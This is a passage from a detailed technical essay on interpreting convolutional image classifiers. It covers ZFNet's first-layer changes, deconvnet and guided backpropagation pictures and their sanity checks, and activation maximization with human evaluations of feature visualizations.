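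The closest thing to a controlled test is in He and Sun (2014), *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, which trained both designs in the same way and without AlexNet's split across two GPUs. AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.0% and ZFNet 14.8%. Denser connections can't explain this 1.2-point gap, and apparently neither can a cap on filter strength, since the paper's description of the training doesn't mention one. The remaining differences are the filter sizes and strides of the first two layers.

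Extra computation doesn't explain the gap either. The five convolutional layers of AlexNet as published need about 0.67 billion multiplications per image. Without the division they need 1.08 billion, and those of an entirely undivided ZFNet need 1.11 billion. Nearly all of the added computation comes from the denser connections, because the second layer's stride of 2 roughly offsets the finer sampling in the first. In tests by He and Sun, a training step took 0.54 seconds for ZFNet and 0.50 seconds for the undivided AlexNet.

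Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, give a reason to doubt that gains from a smaller stride come from reduced aliasing. They trained a close copy of AlexNet on images between 96 and 224 pixels wide, and accuracy rose with image size. They then repeated the experiment, adjusting the first layer's filters and stride so that its pooled feature maps stayed the same size. Most of the benefit of large images came from the larger feature maps in deeper layers, not from finer detail in the image. A smaller stride also enlarges the deeper maps, so it could help for that reason alone.

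This objection doesn't apply to ZFNet because of the stride in its second layer. From that layer on, its maps are the same size as AlexNet's or one unit smaller on each side. In effect, Zeiler and Fergus moved one halving of the resolution from the first layer to the second.

He and Sun tested a similar delay in four networks of their own. They made the max-pooling layers keep every position and had the next convolutional layer shrink the feature maps instead, which didn't increase the computation needed for the convolutions. Top-5 error fell by 0.3 to 1.0 points in all four networks. This is only indirect support because they changed the pooling, not the first layer's stride, but it suggests that shrinking the maps too early loses something useful.

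All of these comparisons reduce the stride and the filter size together, so it is still unclear how much each contributed to the gain. *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), which Fergus co-wrote, states flatly that a larger stride is faster but hurts accuracy. Its "fast" network, with 11 × 11 filters and a stride of 4, had a top-5 error of 16.4%. Its "accurate" network, with 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2, had 14.2% under the same test procedure, but it also had an extra convolutional layer and nearly twice as many connections.

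In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) found an even larger gap between a network modeled on AlexNet (16.7%) and one modeled on ZFNet (13.7%). They trained both the same way, but the second had twice as many filters in each of layers 3 to 5. Training AlexNet's layout with 7 × 7 filters at a stride of 4, and again with 11 × 11 filters at a stride of 2, would separate the effect of filter size from that of stride.

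### How much credit the pictures deserve

Even if finer sampling caused the gain, someone could have thought of it without the pictures. Engineers understood aliasing long before 2012, and a researcher who tried several strides would have noticed that smaller ones worked better. Zeiler and Fergus don't say how many designs they tried. They also had no comparison group, such as a second team that worked on improving AlexNet for as long without seeing its features.

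The pictures were useful in practice because trial and error was slow. Training ZFNet took around 12 days on one GPU, so a hint about which setting to change could save weeks. Zeiler and Fergus lowered top-5 error by another 0.5 points by adding filters to layers 3 to 5, but they don't trace that change to any fault in the pictures.

The pictures also did not reveal a larger problem with the training patches, and drawings of filters hardly could. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained AlexNet on patches cut from the central square of each photograph, and Zeiler and Fergus also used only the central square. Two other teams, Chatfield and colleagues and He and Sun, cut patches from the whole photograph. Both got much lower errors than the original papers for similar designs, and both attributed this mainly to the patches. He and Sun's version of AlexNet had an error of 16.0%, which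 was 2.1 points lower than that of Zeiler and Fergus's copy and also lower than that of the original ZFNet.

The pictures probably helped Zeiler and Fergus find a real weakness, and fixing it probably reduced top-5 error by a little over one percentage point. Cleaner pictures alone wouldn't have shown that the network had improved, so they needed the error rates to confirm it.

### The 2013 contest

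Twenty-four teams took part in the ImageNet contest in 2013, and most of them used convolutional networks. Zeiler won the classification task under the name of a new company, Clarifai, with a top-5 error of 11.7%. A team from the National University of Singapore came second with 13.0%. Zeiler and Fergus's joint entry, ZF, came third with 13.5%.

The organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that Clarifai used the visualization technique to choose its network designs, but doesn't describe the resulting changes. The winning entry also averaged several large networks, which lowered its error by 0.8 points. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists a single Clarifai network at 12.5% error, low enough to win on its own and about 3.5 points better than the best single network that Zeiler and Fergus had published.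 Averaging doesn't explain that improvement, which may or may not have come from using the pictures.

Another entry nearly matched ZF. Howard (2013), in *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification*, reports an error of 13.55%, and *Deep Image* (2015) gives ZF's as 13.51%. He and Sun cite Howard's paper as an example of advanced data augmentation, or training on many altered copies of each photograph. In 2013, better training data could apparently bring a team to about the same error as a better first layer.

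### First layers after ZFNet

The next year's networks went further in the same direction. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, which introduced the VGG family, points out that the best 2013 entries had used smaller filters and strides in the first layer. VGG's own filters are 3 × 3 with a stride of 1, so its first layer skips no positions. This takes a lot of computation. By He and Sun's count, the convolutions in the 16-layer VGG network require more than 13 times as much as ZFNet's.

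ZFNet's compromise lasted longer. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that researchers still use for comparison, also begins with 7 × 7 filters at a stride of 2. But a network with a large stride in its first layer can still be accurate. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the network whose filters fall into eight types, starts with 4 × 4 filters at a stride of 4, so the patches they cover don't overlap. Its top prediction is right for 82.8% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 61.6% for ZFNet. Modern training and many more layers evidently make up for whatever the first layer loses.

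Aliasing got little attention for several years after 2013, even though every later layer that shrinks its feature maps can cause it. In 2018, Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed that moving an image by a single pixel could change a modern network's classification, and they blamed careless subsampling. In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed blurring each feature map slightly before shrinking it, a standard remedy from signal processing that removes patterns too fine for the coarser grid. Zhang found that this made networks more stable when images shifted and somewhat more accurate.

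*Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) tested where in ResNet-50 such blurring helps. Blurring after every layer with a stride above 1, except the first, raised top-1 accuracy from 76.49% to 77.47%. Blurring at every convolutional layer, including those that don't shrink their input, lowered accuracy to as low as 61.00%.

Adding a blur to the first layer also made the network worse. According to the paper, this is because a 7 × 7 filter is large enough to learn any blurring that is needed. AlexNet's larger 11 × 11 filters could also have learned to blur, but many learned fine stripes instead. Those stripes were presumably useful, even though the stride distorted their spacing.

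## Whether backward projections show what the network uses

A deconvnet picture can help someone improve a network even if it doesn't accurately show what a unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures by covering parts of photographs and measuring how the network's responses changed. Later researchers instead randomized the network's weights and found that some backward projections, pictures made by sending a signal from a unit back to the input, stayed almost the same.

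### Covering parts of a photograph

In their occlusion test, Zeiler and Fergus moved a gray square over a photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class and the total activity of the layer-five feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They show the results for three photographs.

One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The strongest map's projection showed the dog's face, and covering the face reduced both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was covered but the ball was still visible, the network's top guess became "tennis ball".

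For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the strongest map responded to faces, while the classification depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps. So even an accurate picture of the strongest feature may not explain the network's classification.

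They also concluded that the drop in the map's activity validated their other pictures. The drop is good evidence that a projection marks the right place, but it provides little evidence about the details drawn there, since a plain crop of the dog's face would have passed the same test. The gray square also adds edges, which could affect the responses.

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network matches up parts of different dogs, which nobody designed it to do. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For every unit in a layer, they noted whether this raised or lowered the response, then compared the directions of change between photographs.

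Suppose that covering the left eye changes four units by +, −, +, + in one dog and +, −, +, − in another. One sign in four differs, so the score is 0.25. A lower score means a more consistent effect. These are the average scores:

| Part covered | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
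| Random part of the dog | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer five, the eyes score clearly lower than random parts, but the ranges for the nose and the random parts overlap. Five photographs make only ten pairs, and each photograph is in four of them, so one unusual dog could change a score considerably.

Position might also explain some of the difference. Dogs facing the camera have their eyes in roughly the same place, while the random patches may have covered different places in different photographs. Each unit in layer five responds to a particular area of the image, so patches in different places affect different units. Units in layer seven aren't tied to particular areas, and the difference almost disappears there. Zeiler and Fergus suggest instead that the upper layers may distinguish between breeds. Covering the same randomly chosen spot in all five photographs would help decide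 between these explanations.

### Three rules for passing back through ReLU

A month after the deconvnet paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described a simpler backward projection that uses the gradient, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast a unit's response changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which computes weight changes during training, can also compute this gradient in a single pass from the unit down to the pixels.

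Near a given photograph, the score S of a class is approximately

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

where I is the list of pixel values, w is the gradient and b is a constant. For a first-layer filter before ReLU, w is simply the filter's weights, and the formula is exact for every image. For a class score, w differs from photograph to photograph. Simonyan and colleagues drew the size of each pixel's entry in w, using the largest of its three color values, and called the result a saliency map.

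These maps look noisy, but they show roughly where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although their network was trained only on class labels. Their top-5 error in locating objects was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own 2012 entry, which used a fully supervised method.

They also showed that a deconvnet computes almost the same thing as the gradient, differing only in how it handles ReLU. Both apply the flipped filters and send the signal back through max pooling to the position of the largest response.

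The following year, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two ReLU rules in a method called guided backpropagation. If x is the value that entered the ReLU on the way up and R is the signal that reaches it on the way down, the three rules are:

- Gradient: pass R on if x > 0, otherwise pass on 0.
- Deconvnet: pass R on if R > 0, otherwise pass on 0.
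- Guided backpropagation: pass R on if x > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass on 0.

Four small cases cover every combination of signs:

| x | R | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When x is 3 and R is −2, the unit was active and reduced the response that the picture is meant to explain. Only the gradient keeps this information. When x is −1 and R is 2, the unit was inactive and contributed nothing to the response, but the deconvnet still passes the signal through it.

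*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that the deconvnet's rule ignores x, so without pooling switches its pictures aren't specific to a photograph. Springenberg and colleagues had run into this problem with a network that had no pooling layers. The deconvnet produced clear pictures for the lower layers without any photograph, with Gabor patterns appearing only in the third layer, but it produced no recognizable structure for the higher layers.

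Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures of this network, and its pictures of CaffeNet, which does have pooling, were cleaner than the deconvnet's. But neither method computes a true gradient, so the values in their pictures do not measure how the response would change. Mahendran and Vedaldi treated all three methods as members of one family and called the meaning of deconvnet pictures "not entirely clear".

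### Pictures that copy the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet largely reconstruct the photograph, no matter which output they start from. Their theory begins with an untrained network with random weights.

A small example shows how such a network can still produce a recognizable picture. The input is a patch of two pixels with values 3 and 0, and the network has eight filters, two copies each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). One copy of each connects to an output unit with weight 1, and the other connects to the same unit with weight −1. Filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a response of 3. The others give −3, which ReLU sets to zero.

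Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters that excite the output. The sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), a dimmer copy of the patch. The gradient also subtracts the active filters that suppress the output, which leaves (0, 0). With truly random weights, the filters cancel imperfectly and leave noise. A deconvnet without pooling adds up all four exciting filters, active or not, and also gets (0, 0).

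Starting from a different output would change which filter copies excite it. But with many random filters, about half of the active ones would still excite the new output, and their sum would still resemble the patch. If the network has max pooling, the deconvnet starts to behave like guided backpropagation, because an inactive filter's zero is rarely the largest value in its neighborhood, so the switches leave it out.

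Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions with a photograph of a tabby cat and an untrained network with 256 filters. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. After they added max pooling, the deconvnet also showed the cat. The small filter size also mattered. A network where each unit drew on the whole image gave a worse picture, even with 70,000 units, than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

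They then used VGG-16, the 16-layer VGG network. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced even fine details of the photograph when the weights were random, but left out some areas, such as parts of the background, when the weights were trained. Training therefore affects the pictures, but this result leaves open whether they show anything specific to the chosen output.

To measure this, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, picked two classes at random for each, and compared the two resulting pictures. The average difference was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed a great deal, while the other two hardly changed.

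The theory is weaker for trained networks. Nie and colleagues explain why all classes get the same picture by pointing out that two units in the first fully connected layer have weights with nearly the same histogram. But a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which input, so the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical histograms even though they select different inputs. The experiments therefore support the conclusion better than the derivation does.

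These experiments all start from a class output, whereas the 2013 pictures start from a feature map in layers two to five. The closest evidence to those pictures comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that projections from different units barely differ, especially in the deepest layers. Together, these results make it doubtful that a detailed picture from layer five shows what one particular unit responds to most strongly, but they cast less doubt on pictures from layer two.

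### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A picture that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with random numbers, working down from the output in 17 stages and comparing each new picture with the original. They also randomized single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on digits and clothing.

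| Method | What it draws | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | effect of a small change in each pixel | large change |
| Grad-CAM | last convolutional layer's maps, weighted by the gradient | large change |
| Guided backpropagation | signal passed back by the rule above | almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | almost none |
| Gradient × input | gradient multiplied by pixel values | outlines stay, signs change |
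| Integrated gradients | a similar product, with gradients averaged between a blank image and the photograph | outlines stay, signs change |

In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray of a child's hand, from a contest in estimating age from bones. They made one picture with a trained network and another with completely random weights, and the two were practically impossible to tell apart.

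They also trained networks on shuffled labels. For a digit, the guided backpropagation picture changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the strokes, so someone could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

The failed pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that sums the responses of one filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, they are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the edge appears in the picture even if the filter is random.

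*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Adebayo and colleagues with showing that the deconvnet also fails, but they didn't test the deconvnet. The direct evidence about it comes from Nie and colleagues.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) offers another reason for such failures, which it calls convergence. A signal passed back through many layers under modified rules can end up as nearly the same pattern wherever it started. Ordinary gradients don't have this problem. The paper also cites work by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues showing that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation can mislead even for a linear model.

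For instance, suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise and a second contains only the same noise. Weights of 1 and −1 cancel the noise and recover the signal exactly. But a drawing of these weights emphasizes both pixels equally, although the second contains no signal.

### In defense of guided backpropagation

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that ordinary test images make the randomization test unfair. A digit is the only thing in its image, so the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one could both highlight it without any fault in the method.

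They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of an image. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. It also highlighted the correct object in images that combined a digit with a geometric shape.

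This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation never reflects what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the pictures by eye, and they mainly compared different networks rather than different outputs of one network. Retraining presumably changed the convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues had found that those layers determine which parts of a photograph get through to the picture, while randomizing the fully connected layers makes little difference. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect the task a network has learned and still produce nearly the same picture for every class.

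In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend guided backpropagation with a different measurement. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the areas each method marked as most important and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation identified important areas substantially better than the gradient did, although it had done worse in the randomization test.

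They give two reasons for the disagreement. First, noisy pictures score well on the randomization test because two unrelated ones have almost nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may explain some of their good results. Second, randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so an area that produces strong activity in the lower layers will usually still contribute strongly to the output.

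Binder and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. Suppose one group of activations is three times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total. By their formula, the weaker group has only about a 10% chance of contributing more. Pictures before and after randomization should therefore share some structure, even if the method is accurate.

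Some members of this team had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that does badly in the randomization test, but the criticism of noise holds regardless. Their blurring test isn't decisive either, because a picture that only outlines the main object will do well if the network also relies on that object. Binder and colleagues accept that a picture should change when the weights do, but they recommend using the randomization test only to check whether the weights have any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

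### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomization test, generally as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless in practice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it alongside other tests and cites its known shortcomings.

The result can also depend on how many layers are randomized. *FedXCrop* (November 2026), a study of crop disease, tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradient pictures over noisy copies of a photograph. After the classifier and the last block of layers were randomized, the pictures still correlated at 0.81 with the originals. Randomizing earlier layers too reduced the correlation to between 0.20 and 0.32. The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its picture depends on simple image structure rather than on anything the classifier learned.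 But the drop after randomizing earlier layers shows that the pictures do depend on what those layers learned.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that pictures made with modified backward rules show the information a network uses, not how important each pixel is. This fits the espresso experiment, but it means that brighter pixels can't be assumed to matter more.

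A picture that changes with the weights may still hide much of what the network computes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares pictures with the paths that signals take through a network and finds almost no relation between the two, so similar pictures can come from different calculations.

### Which uses of the 2013 pictures survive

These objections don't affect the nine photo patches that Zeiler and Fergus printed for each feature map, because they found the patches by measuring responses. The layer-two pictures also remain useful for finding faults, because their signals pass back through only two layers and so have fewer steps at which to pick up the photograph's structure.

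The layer-five pictures can still suggest where a response came from, but they are poor evidence of what distinguishes one unit from its neighbors. Similarly, the exaggerated eyes and noses of the dogs' faces in layer four might show what that map responds to, or might stand out only because they are dark and have sharp edges. Projecting the same photographs from unrelated maps in layer four would show which explanation is right.

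We can't tell from the pictures why the network chose a class. The car photograph showed this in 2013, and the experiments with different class outputs add to the evidence.

The projections can suggest what a map responds to, and covering parts of the image with the gray square can test that explanation. For example, if the map that seemed to respond to grass really does, covering the grass should reduce its activity much more than covering the objects in front.

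## Synthesizing the image that most excites a feature

Activation maximization makes an image from scratch, whereas a deconvnet picture starts from a photograph and can retain the photograph's outlines. The method starts with noise or a blank image, computes how each pixel should change to raise a chosen unit's response, changes all the pixels slightly and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed.

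This method needs no source photograph. But a network accepts any grid of numbers as input, and many of the images that excite a unit most look nothing like photographs. Researchers have found several ways to keep the search close to recognizable images, but each can add something to the picture that didn't come from the unit.

### Climbing the gradient

The program searches for the image x that makes

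a(x) − λR(x)

as large as possible. Here a(x) is the unit's response, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The simplest penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, which stops the program from raising the response just by increasing the contrast. Each step adds a small multiple η of the gradient to the image. A saliency map uses the gradient once, at a photograph, but here the program recomputes it after every step.

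For example, the two-weight filter −1, 1 has the response x₂ − x₁. With λ = 0.1 and η = 1, each step adds −1 − 0.2x₁ to the first pixel and 1 − 0.2x₂ to the second. Starting from 0, 0, the image becomes −1, 1, then −1.8, 1.8, then −2.44, 2.44, and it settles at −5, 5. The result is the filter with more contrast, as it is for any first-layer unit. Without the penalty, the values would grow forever.

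In higher layers, the result can depend on the starting image. Suppose a unit's response is the larger of x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂, so that it detects an edge in either direction. If the left and right pixels start at 0.1 and 0.2, the program makes the right one lighter, and if they start at 0.2 and 0.1, it makes the left one lighter. Both final images excite the unit as strongly as possible, but neither shows that the unit responds to both kinds of edge.

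### From handwritten digits to ImageNet classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), using networks trained without labels on 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of photographs. They rescaled the image after each step to the average strength of the training images, instead of using a penalty.

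Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images for each unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units in its layer, and it mostly excited only the unit it came from. But with 20-pixel patches, different starts no longer led to the same pattern, and they doubted that a single picture could describe a high-level unit for larger images.

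The first-layer filters of one of their networks lacked the usual clean stripes, but the images synthesized for its second layer included Gabor-like patterns. They remark that they might have dismissed the network as a poor model of photographs if they had looked only at the first layer.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) applied the method to larger images in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched it for units that distinguished faces from other things. Of their 37,000 test images, 13,026 showed faces, so labeling every image "no face" would be 64.8% accurate. The best face unit was 81.7% accurate, and the best units for cat faces and human bodies were 74.8% and 76.7% accurate.

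The image synthesized for the face unit looks like a face, and Le and colleagues took this as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when they removed images with faces from the training set, which is good evidence that training on faces mattered. But the original unit misclassified almost one in five test images, and the synthesized image doesn't show how often it made errors.

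In late 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a slightly narrower relative of AlexNet, with a top-5 error of 17.7%. Each output unit in a network trained on labels corresponds to a known class, so they didn't need to search for a goose or an ostrich unit. They started from a blank image, used the squared-pixel penalty, and added the average training image at the end. The pictures are recognizable, though a single one often shows several views or parts of an object.

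Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's raw score rather than its probability, because the probability can rise just by lowering other classes' scores, without making the image look any more like the class. For example, if two classes have scores of 5 and 3, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to 0 raises the first class's probability to 0.99, although its score hasn't changed. When they tried maximizing probabilities, the pictures were less clear.

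### Why plain ascent produces noise

With little or no penalty, the images fill with extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns. One reason is that a color image 227 pixels on a side has 154,587 values, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in a unit's response.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) offers a tentative explanation for why the synthesized patterns are fine rather than coarse. In networks like AlexNet, the five first-layer edge filters with the coarsest patterns had an average response of 90, and the five with the finest had an average of 5.4. For a fine filter to influence a second-layer unit as much as a coarse one, it needs a weight about 17 times as large. A given increase in the fine filter's response then excites the unit about 17 times as much as the same increase in the coarse filter's, so the gradient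 favors fine detail.

Strides and pooling also leave a grid in the gradient. As in a deconvnet picture, filter positions overlap more at some pixels than at others, and repeated steps add this pattern to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, consider this an important part of what causes such patterns but say that the patterns aren't fully understood.

### Blurring and clipping

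Yosinski and colleagues made one or more of four small changes to the image after each gradient step: shrinking all the pixel values, blurring the image, zeroing the faintest pixels, or zeroing the pixels that contributed least to the response. They estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by the gradient, because deleting each pixel in turn would take too long.

One such step is a blur that replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's. A row that alternates between 1 and −1 becomes zero everywhere. In a row with stripes three pixels wide (1 1 1 −1 −1 −1 and so on), the middle pixel of each stripe keeps its full value and the two edge pixels keep half of theirs. The blur removes fine noise and preserves coarse shapes, but it also softens real edges.

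Yosinski et al. (2015) tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognizable images in different styles. Their favorite blurred the image every four steps, shrank the pixel values very little, and used no clipping.

Choosing settings by eye favors pictures that match what people expect, so the gorilla pictures' resemblance to gorillas is weaker evidence of what the network learned. But blurring adds no information about gorillas, so the shape must come from the network. In some pictures, such as those of beetles, the structure spans more than 100 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the network had learned something about whole objects, not just distinctive details such as a jaguar's spots.

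They also built a tool that shows every feature map's response to live video, alongside synthesized images, top photographs and deconvnet pictures. One layer-five map responded most strongly to dogs' faces, and its top nine photographs all contained dogs. It also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthesized images partly showed this, but the nine photographs and their deconvnet projections contained no flowers. Synthesis has an advantage here because the deconvnet can only display what is in the chosen photographs.

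### DeepDream

The method became famous in June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*, which showed pictures made with networks at Google. They too found that a search starting from noise produced a recognizable banana only with a constraint, such as making neighboring pixels similar.

"Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks" shows synthesized images of dumbbells that include muscular arms. It suggests that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the images accurately show what raises the network's dumbbell score, although an arm isn't part of a dumbbell. One could check by covering the arms in real photographs and measuring how far the score falls.

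They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, instead of choosing a single unit. The program maximizes the sum of the squared responses in the layer. The slope of a squared response is twice the response, so a unit responding at 3 gets three times as strong a push as one responding at 1. This process strengthens faint resemblances. For example, a cloud that slightly excites a bird unit becomes more birdlike, which excites the unit more, until a detailed bird appears in the sky.

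On July 1, Google released the code, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe in *DeepDream*. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that it "grew into a small art movement". These pictures show roughly how complex a layer's features are, but they are weaker evidence about a network than images generated from noise, because the starting photograph influences which objects appear.

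### Searching with an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, restricted the search to images that a second network could produce. This generator G turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image. The program adjusts the code instead of the pixels, maximizing

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the code as a vector. It sends the gradient back through the network under study to the image, and from there through the generator to the code.

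The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 responses in the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. During its training, a second network learned to distinguish its images from real ones, which pushed the generator toward realism. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code between zero and an upper limit based on its values for real photographs.

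The images looked almost real and had a convincing overall layout, but the generator drew faces poorly. The results were best for CaffeNet, the network the generator learned from, and worse for GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and ResNet-50. This may be because the generator works better for networks similar to CaffeNet, though the gradient may also degrade as it passes through deeper networks.

A generator trained on over a million photographs makes it harder to tell which parts of a synthesized image come from the unit. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the image for a lawn mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But mowers usually stand on grass in the training photographs, so the generator might add grass that has no effect on the unit. The researchers report evidence that the overall structure of their images doesn't come from the generator. Even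 so, it would be worth testing any particular unit separately, in this case with and without grass.

They also found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognizable it was. Maximizing the response therefore doesn't produce a clear picture by itself, and they too picked the settings that gave the best-looking images.

### Moving the image and changing the coordinates

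In 2017, Olah and colleagues obtained clear pictures without a generator. At each step, before computing the gradient, they randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern survives only if it excites the unit despite these changes.

Shifting also evens out the grid in the gradient. If the gradient alternates 1 2 1 2 and the next step shifts it by one pixel to 2 1 2 1, the two steps add up to a uniform 3 3 3 3.

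They also described the image as a sum of waves and adjusted the amount of each wave instead of each pixel. Photographs contain far more of the coarse waves than the fine ones, so they scaled each wave by its typical amount in photographs, s. The program writes the wave's amount in the image as s × z and adjusts z. If the gradient for that amount is g and the step size is η, a step changes z by ηsg and the amount by ηs²g. For the same gradient, a wave with ten times the typical amount therefore changes by 100 times as much. They treated colors similarly, using measured correlations between red, green and blue.

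This rescaling changes the steps the search takes, so a search that stops after 2,560 steps, as theirs did, ends at a different image. It doesn't rule out any image or change which one excites the unit most. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also makes the results more natural. Either way, the pictures look natural partly because the researchers built statistics from photographs into the method.

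A single synthesized image may show only one of several patterns that excite a feature. "Feature Visualization" (2017) addresses this by generating several images at once and rewarding them for differing from each other. For one unit in InceptionV1, a single image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur. Photographs that strongly excited the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a furlike color and texture. But the reward for variety can also add irrelevant details, so the images still need checking against photographs. The Circuits researchers later relied heavily on such images.

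### What people learn from the pictures

Until 2020, researchers mostly judged these pictures by how clear they looked. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured whether the pictures helped people predict a feature map's response. Participants looked at reference images for a map, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

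People answered correctly 82% of the time with synthesized images made by the 2017 method, and 92% of the time with photographs that strongly excited the map. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. Photographs helped more in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly chosen maps. When people saw only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with a synthesized image and 73% with a photograph.

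The synthesized images are therefore informative, but less so than the photographs that Zeiler and Fergus had already printed beside their projections. The test somewhat favors photographs, because the two choices were also photographs and a participant could succeed by matching overall appearance without working out what the feature map responds to.

In 2021, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tried a task in which such matching helps less. Participants saw a photograph with a square covering one of two places and judged which placement would change the unit's response more. The task adapts the gray-square test of Zeiler and Fergus by having people predict the square's effect. It tests the usual argument for synthesized images, which is that they separate what causes a response from what merely appears alongside it.

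| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthesized images | 68% |
| Other visualizations, including strongly exciting photographs | 66% to 67% |

The margins of error were three or four percentage points, so synthesized images had no detectable advantage. It is just as important that none of the pictures helped much more than seeing none at all. People can often guess which part of a photograph matters without them.

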